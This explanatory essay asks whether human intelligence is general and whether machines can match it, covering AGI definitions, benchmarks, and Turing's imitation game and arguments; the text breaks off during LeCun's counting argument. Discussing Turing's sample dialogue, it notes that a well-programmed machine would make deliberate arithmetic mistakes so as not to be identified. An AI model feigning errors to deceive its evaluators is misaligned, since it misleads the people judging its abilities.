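# How general human intelligence is, and whether people can build machines that match it

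## The three questions and the terms they use

General intelligence is competence, or the ability to learn, across a wide range of tasks. A person can cook, argue about the rent, find the way home and, after some years of study, read X-rays. Most writers on artificial intelligence use that versatility as their example of general intelligence, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out that it is the only example they have. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with general intelligence, and most definitions compare the system with people.

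The psychologist Alison Gopnik, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, denied that general intelligence exists in either people or machines. She argued that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, but for much the same reason they are poor at long-term planning.

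Arguments about AGI tend to run three questions together:

- Do people have a definite property called general intelligence?
- Can people build systems with their own capabilities?
- Should people be the standard by which anyone judges how general a system is?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. If people are specialists, good at what their ancestors needed and poor at nearly everything else, an engineer could still build a machine that did every job a person does, equally well and with the same weaknesses. The machine would match people, but neither would be general. A machine as specialised as people could also win the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages.

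The choice of standard can also be separated from the other questions. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, expects machines to surpass people and calls the human level "an arbitrary point". An employer deciding whether to buy a system, however, has good reason to compare it with the staff, whatever psychologists conclude about their intelligence.

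In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that human intelligence is general "in any meaningful way", yet they want the field to aim for machines that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. This combination of views is less common. They also point out that "people" can mean either a single educated adult, who has a broad set of ordinary skills, or humanity as a whole, which includes surgeons, plumbers and chess champions. No adult is all of these, so a claim about the range of human ability can be true of humanity without being true of any individual.

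### Four senses of "general"

"General" is the more ambiguous word in the phrase. It has at least four meanings in this literature, and a person or machine can be general in one sense but not in the others.

A laptop that does accounts and plays chess can also carry out any other computation that a computer can, given the right program and enough memory and time. Computer scientists call this a universal machine. However, the laptop does accounts by running a program that someone wrote, not by having learned accountancy.

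General intelligence can also mean the ability to learn anything, much as a child can learn any language. A child born in Seoul and raised in Oslo grows up speaking Norwegian, and would have learned Swahili if raised in Mombasa. "Anything" cannot be quite literal, because a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

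General intelligence can also mean success in many environments. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak is usually credited with the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Most adults would manage by opening a few cupboards, finding the mugs and working out how to turn on the coffee maker. A machine passes if it reaches the goal in an unfamiliar place, whether it learned the skill or was built with it. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence in this sense, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

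Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense. In a school class, the pupils near the top in arithmetic tend to be near the top in vocabulary too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) stresses that in psychology the term describes this correlation between scores, not how many abilities somebody has. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a single statistical dimension, called the general factor or *g*.

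The statistic behind this is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, they rise and fall together perfectly. At 0, a pupil's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other. At −1, the better a pupil does on one test, the worse they do on the other. Suppose three pupils score 10, 20 and 30 in arithmetic and 50, 60 and 70 in vocabulary. The correlation is 1, even though all three are bad at arithmetic, because a correlation doesn't measure how good anyone is. It also describes a group, so it can't be calculated for one pupil with one pair of scores.

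Krakauer applied the same calculation to AI, with models in place of pupils. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, correlated at 0.96. Scores on a coding test and a harder version of MMLU correlated at 0.04, which is almost no relation. Some of these figures may rest on as few as five models, and with so few, the 0.04 could easily be due to chance in which models Krakauer had data for.

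Much confusion comes from using "general intelligence" in different senses without noticing. When psychologists report that they have found general intelligence in people, they are describing how test scores vary across people. Someone who concludes from this that people can learn anything has mistaken it for a claim about how much a single mind can learn.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

AI researchers mostly study generality through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. To compare systems with people, researchers also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

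ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a result can depend on how a test is run and which people the system is compared with. The benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. With the standard setup, it scored 62.7%. With a connection that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. It also used fewer actions than the median human, the midpoint of the group tested, on 96% of the levels. That comparison depends on who was in the group, since keen puzzle-gamers would presumably have needed fewer actions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

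Benchmark scores can also overstate how much useful work an AI system can do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Designers often calibrate a benchmark against earlier AI systems rather than people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model specifically for the test, much as a teacher coaches a student for the SAT.

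### What would make the property well-defined

Height is a well-defined property. Two people with tape measures will agree about a third person's height, and nobody needs to ask which tape they used. For general intelligence to be a property in anything like that way, a claim about it would have to come with:

1. a stated range of tasks;
2. a measure of success on them, including how much time, memory and outside help is allowed;
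3. results that stay roughly the same when somebody else picks the tests from that range;
4. a reason for any threshold, if the claim is that something is or is not "general".

The measure should account for outside help because it changes the answer so much. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is very tedious for a person without a computer and trivial with one.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a formal version of much of this list. For a finite set of tasks, his measure of an agent's generality is a weighted average:

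G(A) = Σ μ(τ) · Π(τ, A; B)

Here Π(τ, A; B) is how well agent A does on task τ within a budget B of time, memory and other resources, and μ(τ) is the weight on that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. An adult might score 0.9 on holding a conversation and 0.1 on mental multiplication of long numbers. With 90% of the weight on conversation and 10% on multiplication, G is 0.82. If the weights are swapped, G falls to 0.18, even though the adult's abilities are the same.

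Majumdar's proof that generality is relative uses an extreme case. If the pass mark lies between an agent's scores on two tasks, the agent passes when all the weight is on the task it does well and fails when all the weight is on the other. The mathematics is almost trivial, and nobody would accept a test with only one task, but the proof does rule out generality without a specified range of tasks. Within a stated range, different fair samples of tasks may still give similar results, and Majumdar allows that restricting the permitted weightings can make a claim of generality coherent. The third requirement is therefore stability within a range, not across every conceivable task.

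A related theorem shows that a small change in how tasks are weighted can stop an agent from counting as broad. For example, if a broad agent must succeed on at least 95% of tasks by weight, an agent that meets this standard but cannot do a certain task will no longer qualify if 6% of the weight is moved onto that task. Majumdar describes the necessary shift as arbitrarily small, which seems too strong because the theorem only covers shifts larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates, 5% in this case. Still, 6% is a small shift, and two reasonable test designers could easily differ by more.

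Which model is "more capable" depends on which benchmarks are combined. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an overall score of 166 for Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164.

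Thresholds are harder to justify than measures. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten varied tasks and proposed that a system completing at least eight would give strong evidence of generality. Eight is a sensible pass mark, but it is hard to see what would separate a system that managed eight from one that managed seven. Universality in computing is a less arbitrary threshold. A machine that is not universal cannot perform some computations, whatever program it runs. Once a machine is universal, better hardware can give it more speed or memory but does not let it perform a new class of computations.

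*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most explicit recent attempt to define AGI. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory, measured with tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. It is less clear whether there is a reason for setting the threshold at the human level. As Goldfeder and colleagues describe the argument, people are the standard because they are the only known example of general intelligence. This persuades only readers who already accept that people are general and are the right standard.

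### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland on how new technologies might upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. The definition is about whether machines can replace people, so a reader can apply it without deciding whether human intelligence is general.

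Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He liked the echo of the psychologists' *g*, so the statistical sense of "general" was mixed up with the others from early on. He also conceded that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

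The term caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, and who wanted to return to broadly capable machines. In 1970 Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. But robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and definitions dropped physical work, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter defined it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

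The meaning of AGI also grew in another direction. Musser describes how people came to equate generality with superhuman ability, although breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the type of system behind today's chatbots) were broad but not very good. Because the term is so loose, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about AGI. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed whether that counted, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The executives who declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived gave no definition.

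In December 2026, it is easier to say what AI systems can do than what to call them. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI had helped to find passed independent verification, according to The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026). Mathematicians had failed to settle the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since 1859. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, has called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. "Jagged" means that a system's abilities are far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others.

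## Turing's question and his argument that the answer is yes

The British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether a machine could do what people do with their minds, and he thought that one could. His main reason came from how computers work, so he did not have to show that human intelligence is general. He set out his views in four texts. He wrote *Intelligent Machinery* (1948) as a report for the National Physical Laboratory, a British government research centre. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) introduced the imitation game to readers of the philosophy journal *Mind*. He returned to the subject on BBC radio in a talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), and in a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952).

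*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes Turing's 1950 paper as the successor to his 1947 talk and 1948 report, which contain more of the mathematics but stayed unpublished in his lifetime. The 1950 paper is by far the best known of the three.

### Why he replaced "Can machines think?"

Turing opened the 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. Answering it would first require defining "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage determined the definitions, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he wanted to replace it with one that an experiment could settle.

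Turing also wanted to leave out human traits that are irrelevant to thought. In 1952 he told listeners that he was not interested in the fact that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge, since being made of hard material doesn't show that a machine can't think. The imitation game hides looks and voices for the same reason. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

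Turing admitted that the new question was not the same as the old one, only close enough for his purpose. He also kept using the word "think". In the radio talk, he spoke of programming a machine to imitate a brain, and offered "to think" as a shorter but less accurate way of saying this.

### The rules of the imitation game

The game starts without a machine:

1. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C) sits in another. C knows the other two only as X and Y.
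2. C puts questions to X and Y, who reply in typing, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter connected to another by wire).
3. A tries to make C guess wrongly, and may lie. B tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.
4. C decides which of them is the man and which is the woman.
5. The organisers play the game again with a machine in A's place.
6. They compare how often interrogators guess wrongly in the two versions. The machine does well if interrogators are wrong as often with the machine as they were with the man.

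Popular accounts usually leave out the comparison at the end, though it sets the standard for the machine. The game between the man and the woman provides a human baseline, so if men fooled the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine would have to do so in about 40% too. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called that game a "red herring", but Jack Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2004) treats it as part of the scoring, which fits Turing's text better.

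Turing was less clear about whom the machine should pretend to be. If the rules are read literally, it pretends to be a woman, as A did. But later in the paper a man takes the part of B, and in 1952 Turing said the machine had to pretend to be a man. Copeland concludes that Turing probably never meant the machine to impersonate a woman in particular.

The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample questions, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, claiming no talent for poetry, and solves a chess problem in 15 seconds. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The error was probably deliberate, because Turing explains later in the paper that an interrogator could identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic, so a well-programmed one would make mistakes on purpose.

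Turing changed the rules for the 1952 discussion. A jury replaces the single interrogator, and each jury judges quite a number of times, sometimes with a real man answering. To pass, the machine has to fool "a considerable proportion" of the jury. Jurors may ask anything, and what they type need not be a question. The machine may use "all sorts of tricks". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes that these would include posing as a foreigner who knows little of the local language and culture. That seems a weakness in the rules, because jurors learn less about what a machine can do when it can excuse its ignorance.

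### The forecast

Turing forecast that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling correctly which player was which. These computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes, which is half of what he estimated for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

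An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time, so interrogators who were right 70% of the time would still be doing better than chance. The 70% figure would match the standard in the rules only if the men in the original game also fooled interrogators 30% of the time, and Turing gave no figure for them. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

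His other forecasts do not quite agree with this one. In the 1951 talk he said that by the end of the century people would probably find it "extremely difficult" to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's. In 1952 Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", and Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance. Proudfoot cites this reply against the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass the test around the year 2000. She is right about the 1952 reply, and the five-minute forecast does not predict a pass, but the 1951 remark comes close to predicting one. Turing may have had easier questioning in mind in 1951, or he may have grown more cautious by 1952.

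### The argument from universality

Turing expected machines to get so far because he had described a universal machine in a 1936 paper, and the electronic computers of the late 1940s were practical versions of it, except that their storage was limited.

He explained them by comparison with a human computer, which was then a job title. The human computer calculates by following fixed rules from a book and has as much paper as the job needs. In the machine, a store replaces both the paper and the rule book. An executive unit performs single operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control takes the instructions in the right order. Some instructions are conditional. For example, if position 4505 in the store contains 0, the machine goes next to the instruction in position 6707, and otherwise it carries on. These instructions let the machine repeat a few steps until some condition holds,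 so a short program can do a very long job.

Turing's example of a machine that a computer could imitate was a wheel with three positions. The wheel moves to the next position once a second unless somebody holds it still with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A table with six entries describes the wheel completely, giving one result for each combination of the three positions and two lever settings. A computer with this table in its memory can work out when the lamp would light and report it. Someone who saw only the reports could not tell the computer from the wheel.

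The same method works for far more complicated machines, as long as they move between definite states. Turing called these discrete-state machines. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states, so nobody could write out its table. But another computer with enough storage would not need the table, because it could calculate each new state from the last.

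In the radio talk Turing applied this to the brain. His argument runs as follows:

1. A digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can imitate any machine that takes in data and later gives out results, as long as its behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation.
2. The human brain, so far as its intellectual behaviour goes, is a machine of that kind.
3. Therefore a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can imitate the intellectual behaviour of the human brain.

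Turing also said that a computer which imitated a brain in this way "will also be a brain". According to Copeland's summary of the 1951 talk, such a machine deserves to be called a brain because only intellectual behaviour counts. A reader can accept Turing's conclusion that a computer could imitate a brain without accepting that it would be one.

Only the computer has to be universal for the argument to work. The brain just has to be one of the many machines that a computer can imitate, like the wheel, so the argument works equally well if people are specialists. Writers who use universality to show that people can learn anything are making a different argument.

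### Whether the brain is that kind of machine

Few people dispute what Turing said about computers, so his argument depends mainly on his claim about the brain. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, calls this claim controversial, though it has a long history in materialist philosophy. Turing did not claim to have proved it. He introduced it with an "if" and said that people could reasonably challenge his assumptions. In the 1950 paper he admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he spent most of his effort answering objections.

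Turing conceded that nobody knew how to calculate what a brain would do. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes such a prediction impossible even in theory. Turing reported this argument in the talk but did not answer it.

Turing had, however, answered a similar objection in his 1950 paper. The nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small difference in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. A computer that worked in definite steps would therefore eventually go wrong if it tried to predict exactly what a brain would do. Turing replied with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities, so it is slightly inaccurate. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what value the analyser will give for π, but it could pick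 at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell which machine was answering.

This reply makes the claim about the brain much easier to accept, because the computer only has to give an answer that a person might well have given, not predict what a particular person will say next. The reply also seems to answer most of Eddington's point. If quantum events make the brain's behaviour partly random, a computer with a random element could reproduce the spread of likely answers. It would fail only if the brain did something whose probabilities no computer could work out, even approximately.

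Turing also considered an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. For example, a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one doesn't cover a light showing both. He agreed that no set of rules could be complete. But the rules people consciously follow are different from the laws of nature that govern their bodies, and only those laws matter to whether a person is a kind of machine. Failing to find the laws is weak evidence that there are none. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its next reply from earlier ones, even though a simple set of rules produced them all.

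Telepathy seems to have troubled Turing more than any other objection. He believed that the statistical evidence for it was "overwhelming", and he called the argument based on it quite a strong one. If people could read minds, an interrogator could ask both players to name the suit of a hidden card, and the human would do better than chance. Turing proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". Few scientists would now accept the evidence, but the passage shows that he thought upsetting his case would require discovering a human ability that no calculation could reproduce.

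Turing also conceded in 1951 that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, unless storage improved. In the 1952 discussion, Newman pointed out that the Manchester computer could find the best move in chess by analysing every variation, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that this time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty". He was fairly hopeful about speed, because parts of the computers of 1950 worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But he did not know what the brain calculates, so he could not know how many steps a computer would need.

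Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a suitable program exists, not how to find it. In the talk, Turing compared the problem to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer doesn't have enough paper, and wouldn't know what to write even with more. He said the wisest criticism of the phrase "electronic brain" was that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, and he fully agreed with it.

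### The child machine

Turing first estimated how long it would take to write the program by hand. He could produce about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people would have to work steadily for fifty years to write the 10⁹ digits he thought sufficient, even if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a faster method.

Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. People could write a program to simulate a child, which would be much simpler than one to simulate an adult, and then teach it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Programmers might find it easy to copy a brain with so little mechanism. Teaching the program would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

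Turing did not expect the first child machine to be right, so he proposed building one, seeing how well it learned, then trying another and keeping the better design. He compared this with evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The experimenter ought to be quicker, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it, whereas evolution depends on a helpful mutation arising by chance.

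The machine's education would include punishment signals, which would make it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward signals, which would make it more likely to. Turing saw that this would convey information very slowly, because a pupil taught only this way cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing each word, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. So the machine would need another channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give it facts and orders. The machine would not need legs, or perhaps even eyes. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to show that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

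Turing had already tried something similar. His 1948 report describes "unorganised machines", networks of simple two-state units, rather like nerve cells, with largely random connections. He suggested that an infant's cortex (the brain's outer layer) is an unorganised machine that training organises. He simulated one of these machines with pencil and paper and trained it until it became a universal machine, but he admitted that his method was too unlike the way people really teach children. In the 1950 paper he wrote that he had taught a child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Copeland thinks this was probably the same work.

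The proposal matters to his argument because it means people could build a mind without understanding how it works. A teacher, Turing wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. In ordinary programming, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. In the radio talk he compared giving a machine its program to planting a seed, which comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination. He also thought that trying to make a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think.

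How much work a child machine saves depends on how little mechanism a newborn brain has. Turing offered no evidence that it has little, and called the idea a hope. If evolution has built a great deal into the infant brain, anyone building a child machine must discover what is there or find a substitute. Turing's universality argument would still hold, because the program would still exist, but finding it would be much harder than he supposed.

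### Lovelace's objection

The child machine is also his best answer to an objection based on Ada Lovelace's 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Critics of machine intelligence took this to mean that a computer can only carry out its programmer's ideas.

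Lovelace's remark came up repeatedly in the 1951 radio series on computers that included Turing's talk. According to Jones, the physicist Douglas Hartree accepted it, Newman had reservations, and Turing rejected its usual interpretation. Turing noticed that critics tended to add the word "only" to Lovelace's statement that the engine can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. He agreed that a working computer does exactly what people order it to do, but they may still have no idea what their orders will lead to.

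In the 1950 paper he also replied that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency". This reply is weaker than it looks, because he attributed the surprises largely to his own hurried calculations, and even a badly made clock can surprise its owner without being creative. Turing expected critics to say that any creativity in such cases was his, not the machine's. But he was right to question an assumption behind the objection. People tend to imagine that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, so working them out can produce nothing new. If that were true, a mathematician who knew the axioms of geometry would learn nothing from proving a theorem.

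A machine that learns is a more direct answer to Lovelace's objection. Its behaviour depends on what has happened to it since it was programmed, so the programmer is no longer the only source of what it does. This seems paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do and so cannot change. Turing explained that the rules that change are less basic ones with only temporary validity, while those that govern the learning stay fixed. He thought readers might see a parallel in the Constitution of the United States. A sceptic can still object that the original program and the lessons came from people. But a child's lessons also come from people, and Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

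### The objection from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Some people concluded that machines have a limit that human minds do not. If they are right, the brain is not a machine that a computer can imitate.

Turing preferred to discuss a related result of his own, which is directly about machines. Suppose M is a machine that answers yes-or-no questions about other machines. Someone builds another machine, N, which runs a copy of M on the question "Will N ever answer 'Yes'?" If the copy of M answers "Yes", N never answers. If it answers "No", N answers "Yes". So M either answers the question wrongly or never answers it. This works for any such machine M, however much storage and time it has.

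Turing's short reply was that people had only asserted, without proof, that human minds are free of such limits. He did not think it entirely foolish to feel superior when a machine gets such a question wrong. But people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to be pleased about a machine's mistake. They have also shown themselves superior only to that machine, since another could answer the same question, though it would fail on a different one. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, Turing wrote, "but then again there might be other machines cleverer again".

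This shows that the objection needs an extra premise, that a human mind could answer every question of this kind correctly. Nobody has shown that a person could do so when the machine is enormously complicated. The argument does not prove that people have the same limits as machines, and Turing didn't say that it did. The theorem also has little bearing on the imitation game. An interrogator with five minutes and a teleprinter would need the machine's full design to ask a question it could not answer correctly, and an ordinary human witness could not answer that question either.

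### What Turing did not claim

In the 1952 discussion, Turing said "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", though many writers have credited him with defining it as passing his test. If he had to define it, he said, he could probably say only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head. To avoid begging the question, he suggested the name "Grade A" for machines that passed the test. Jones finds "a sort of definition" in the 1951 talk, where Turing treated imitating a brain and thinking as roughly equivalent. But Turing called that wording less accurate as he used it, so it is weak evidence that he meant to define thinking.

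The 1950 paper contains a better reason to doubt that Turing meant the game as a definition of thinking. Turing pointed out that if a man pretended to be a computer, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine might likewise lose the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not worry anyone if a machine does play well. Copeland therefore reads success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He argues that it is sufficient in the actual world, because an unthinking machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation would be far too large to build.

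Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal the brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that people have no direct access to each other's feelings either, and that instead of arguing about it they keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He wanted to apply the same standard to machines. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious and did not claim that his game explains it, but he thought people could run the experiment without solving the mystery first.

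Turing's fullest statement about intelligence is in his 1948 report, where he called it an "emotional" concept rather than a mathematical one. He wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends on their own state of mind and training as well as on the thing itself. Someone who can predict and explain what a machine does is not tempted to call it intelligent, but someone who hasn't worked out its rules may be. On this view, intelligence is not well-defined in the way height is, because two observers could disagree about whether a machine is intelligent without either being mistaken about what it does.

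The report also contains an early version of the game, limited to chess. A poor player faces either another poor player or a person working through a chess program on paper, and has to tell which. Turing said he had tried something similar, and that the player may find it quite difficult. The 1950 game deals with the dependence on observers by specifying them. It measures how often average interrogators guess wrong in a fixed time, and two experimenters could agree on that figure. The result still depends on the interrogators as well as the machine, so more experienced ones might produce a different figure.

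Turing did not offer a theory of general intelligence. In 2026 four researchers argued in a commentary in *Nature* that AI systems had general intelligence. They assumed that people have it too, and thought Turing would have assumed the same. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran questioned this in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, writing that Turing had a clear idea of universality for computation but that it is not at all clear he would have applied it to intelligence. Apart from its title, Turing's 1950 paper uses the word "intelligence" only once, about the person designing the machine. Easwaran also pointed out that a universal machine generally runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates. If intelligence includes responding in good time, an imitation could have all the abilities of the original and still be less intelligent.

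The 1950 paper comes closest to discussing breadth in a list of things that critics thought a machine could never do, one of which was to have "as much diversity of behaviour as a man". Turing replied in one sentence that this was just a way of saying that a machine cannot have much storage capacity. That reply may be enough for a machine that stores a separate program for each task, but it doesn't explain how a machine or a person comes to do well at something that nobody prepared them for.

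## Whether people can learn anything or are specialists

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said in *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people are under an illusion when they think of themselves as general. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

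The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes much of Hassabis's reply. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning, but argued that a general system could "in theory, in the Turing Machine sense" learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is the idealised computer that Turing described in his 1936 paper. Hassabis considers both human brains and the large AI models known as foundation models to be approximate Turing machines.

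LeCun had held his view for years. In an earlier talk, reported by Columbia Engineering, he said that people don't notice the problems they are unable to imagine. He also said that machines could reach human-level intelligence, so he objects only to the word "general".

Hassabis and LeCun disagree partly because Hassabis was describing what the brain's design would allow with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun was describing what a brain can do with the time and memory it has.

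### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues published a fuller case in February 2026. They think it is circular for people to call themselves general, because people define generality by what they can do themselves. They argue that evolution made people good at surviving in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier than walking for a computer.

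The paper says that people adapt remarkably well, since the same child could grow up to be a doctor or a plumber, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". It is hard to say what that range is, because people learn to read, fly aircraft and do calculus, and nobody's ancestors evolved to do any of these. Either the range is very wide or people adapt well outside it. To test the claim, somebody would have to describe the range without first looking at what people have learned.

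Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favor specialization. In biology, an organism suited to many environments is rarely the best adapted to any one of them. In AI, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier systems because its designers concentrated on that task. If a learner had to spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task would get almost none.

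This last step treats every task as separate. But a child who learns to count has learned part of shopping, music and chemistry with the same effort. The paper acknowledges that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure, though it can also hurt when they conflict. How much a learner loses by being broad therefore depends on how much real tasks have in common, which the argument from finite energy doesn't establish.

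A better argument concerns planning. In the worst case, the time needed to find a plan grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large ones. Specialists can avoid the worst cases by sticking to problems whose structure makes them easier to solve. This is a good reason to think nobody could be competent at every planning problem, but it applies to machines as much as to people.

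Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people can't learn every computable task, whatever he calls that ability. They doubt that a brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but they think it would make little difference if it were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". LeCun has tried to calculate the size of that sliver.

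### LeCun's counting argument

LeCun gave an early version of the calculation in an interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, and added an estimate for the brain during the dispute with Hassabis. It runs as follows:

1. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. Suppose that each fibre is either on or off. At any moment the brain then receives a pattern of a million ones and zeros.
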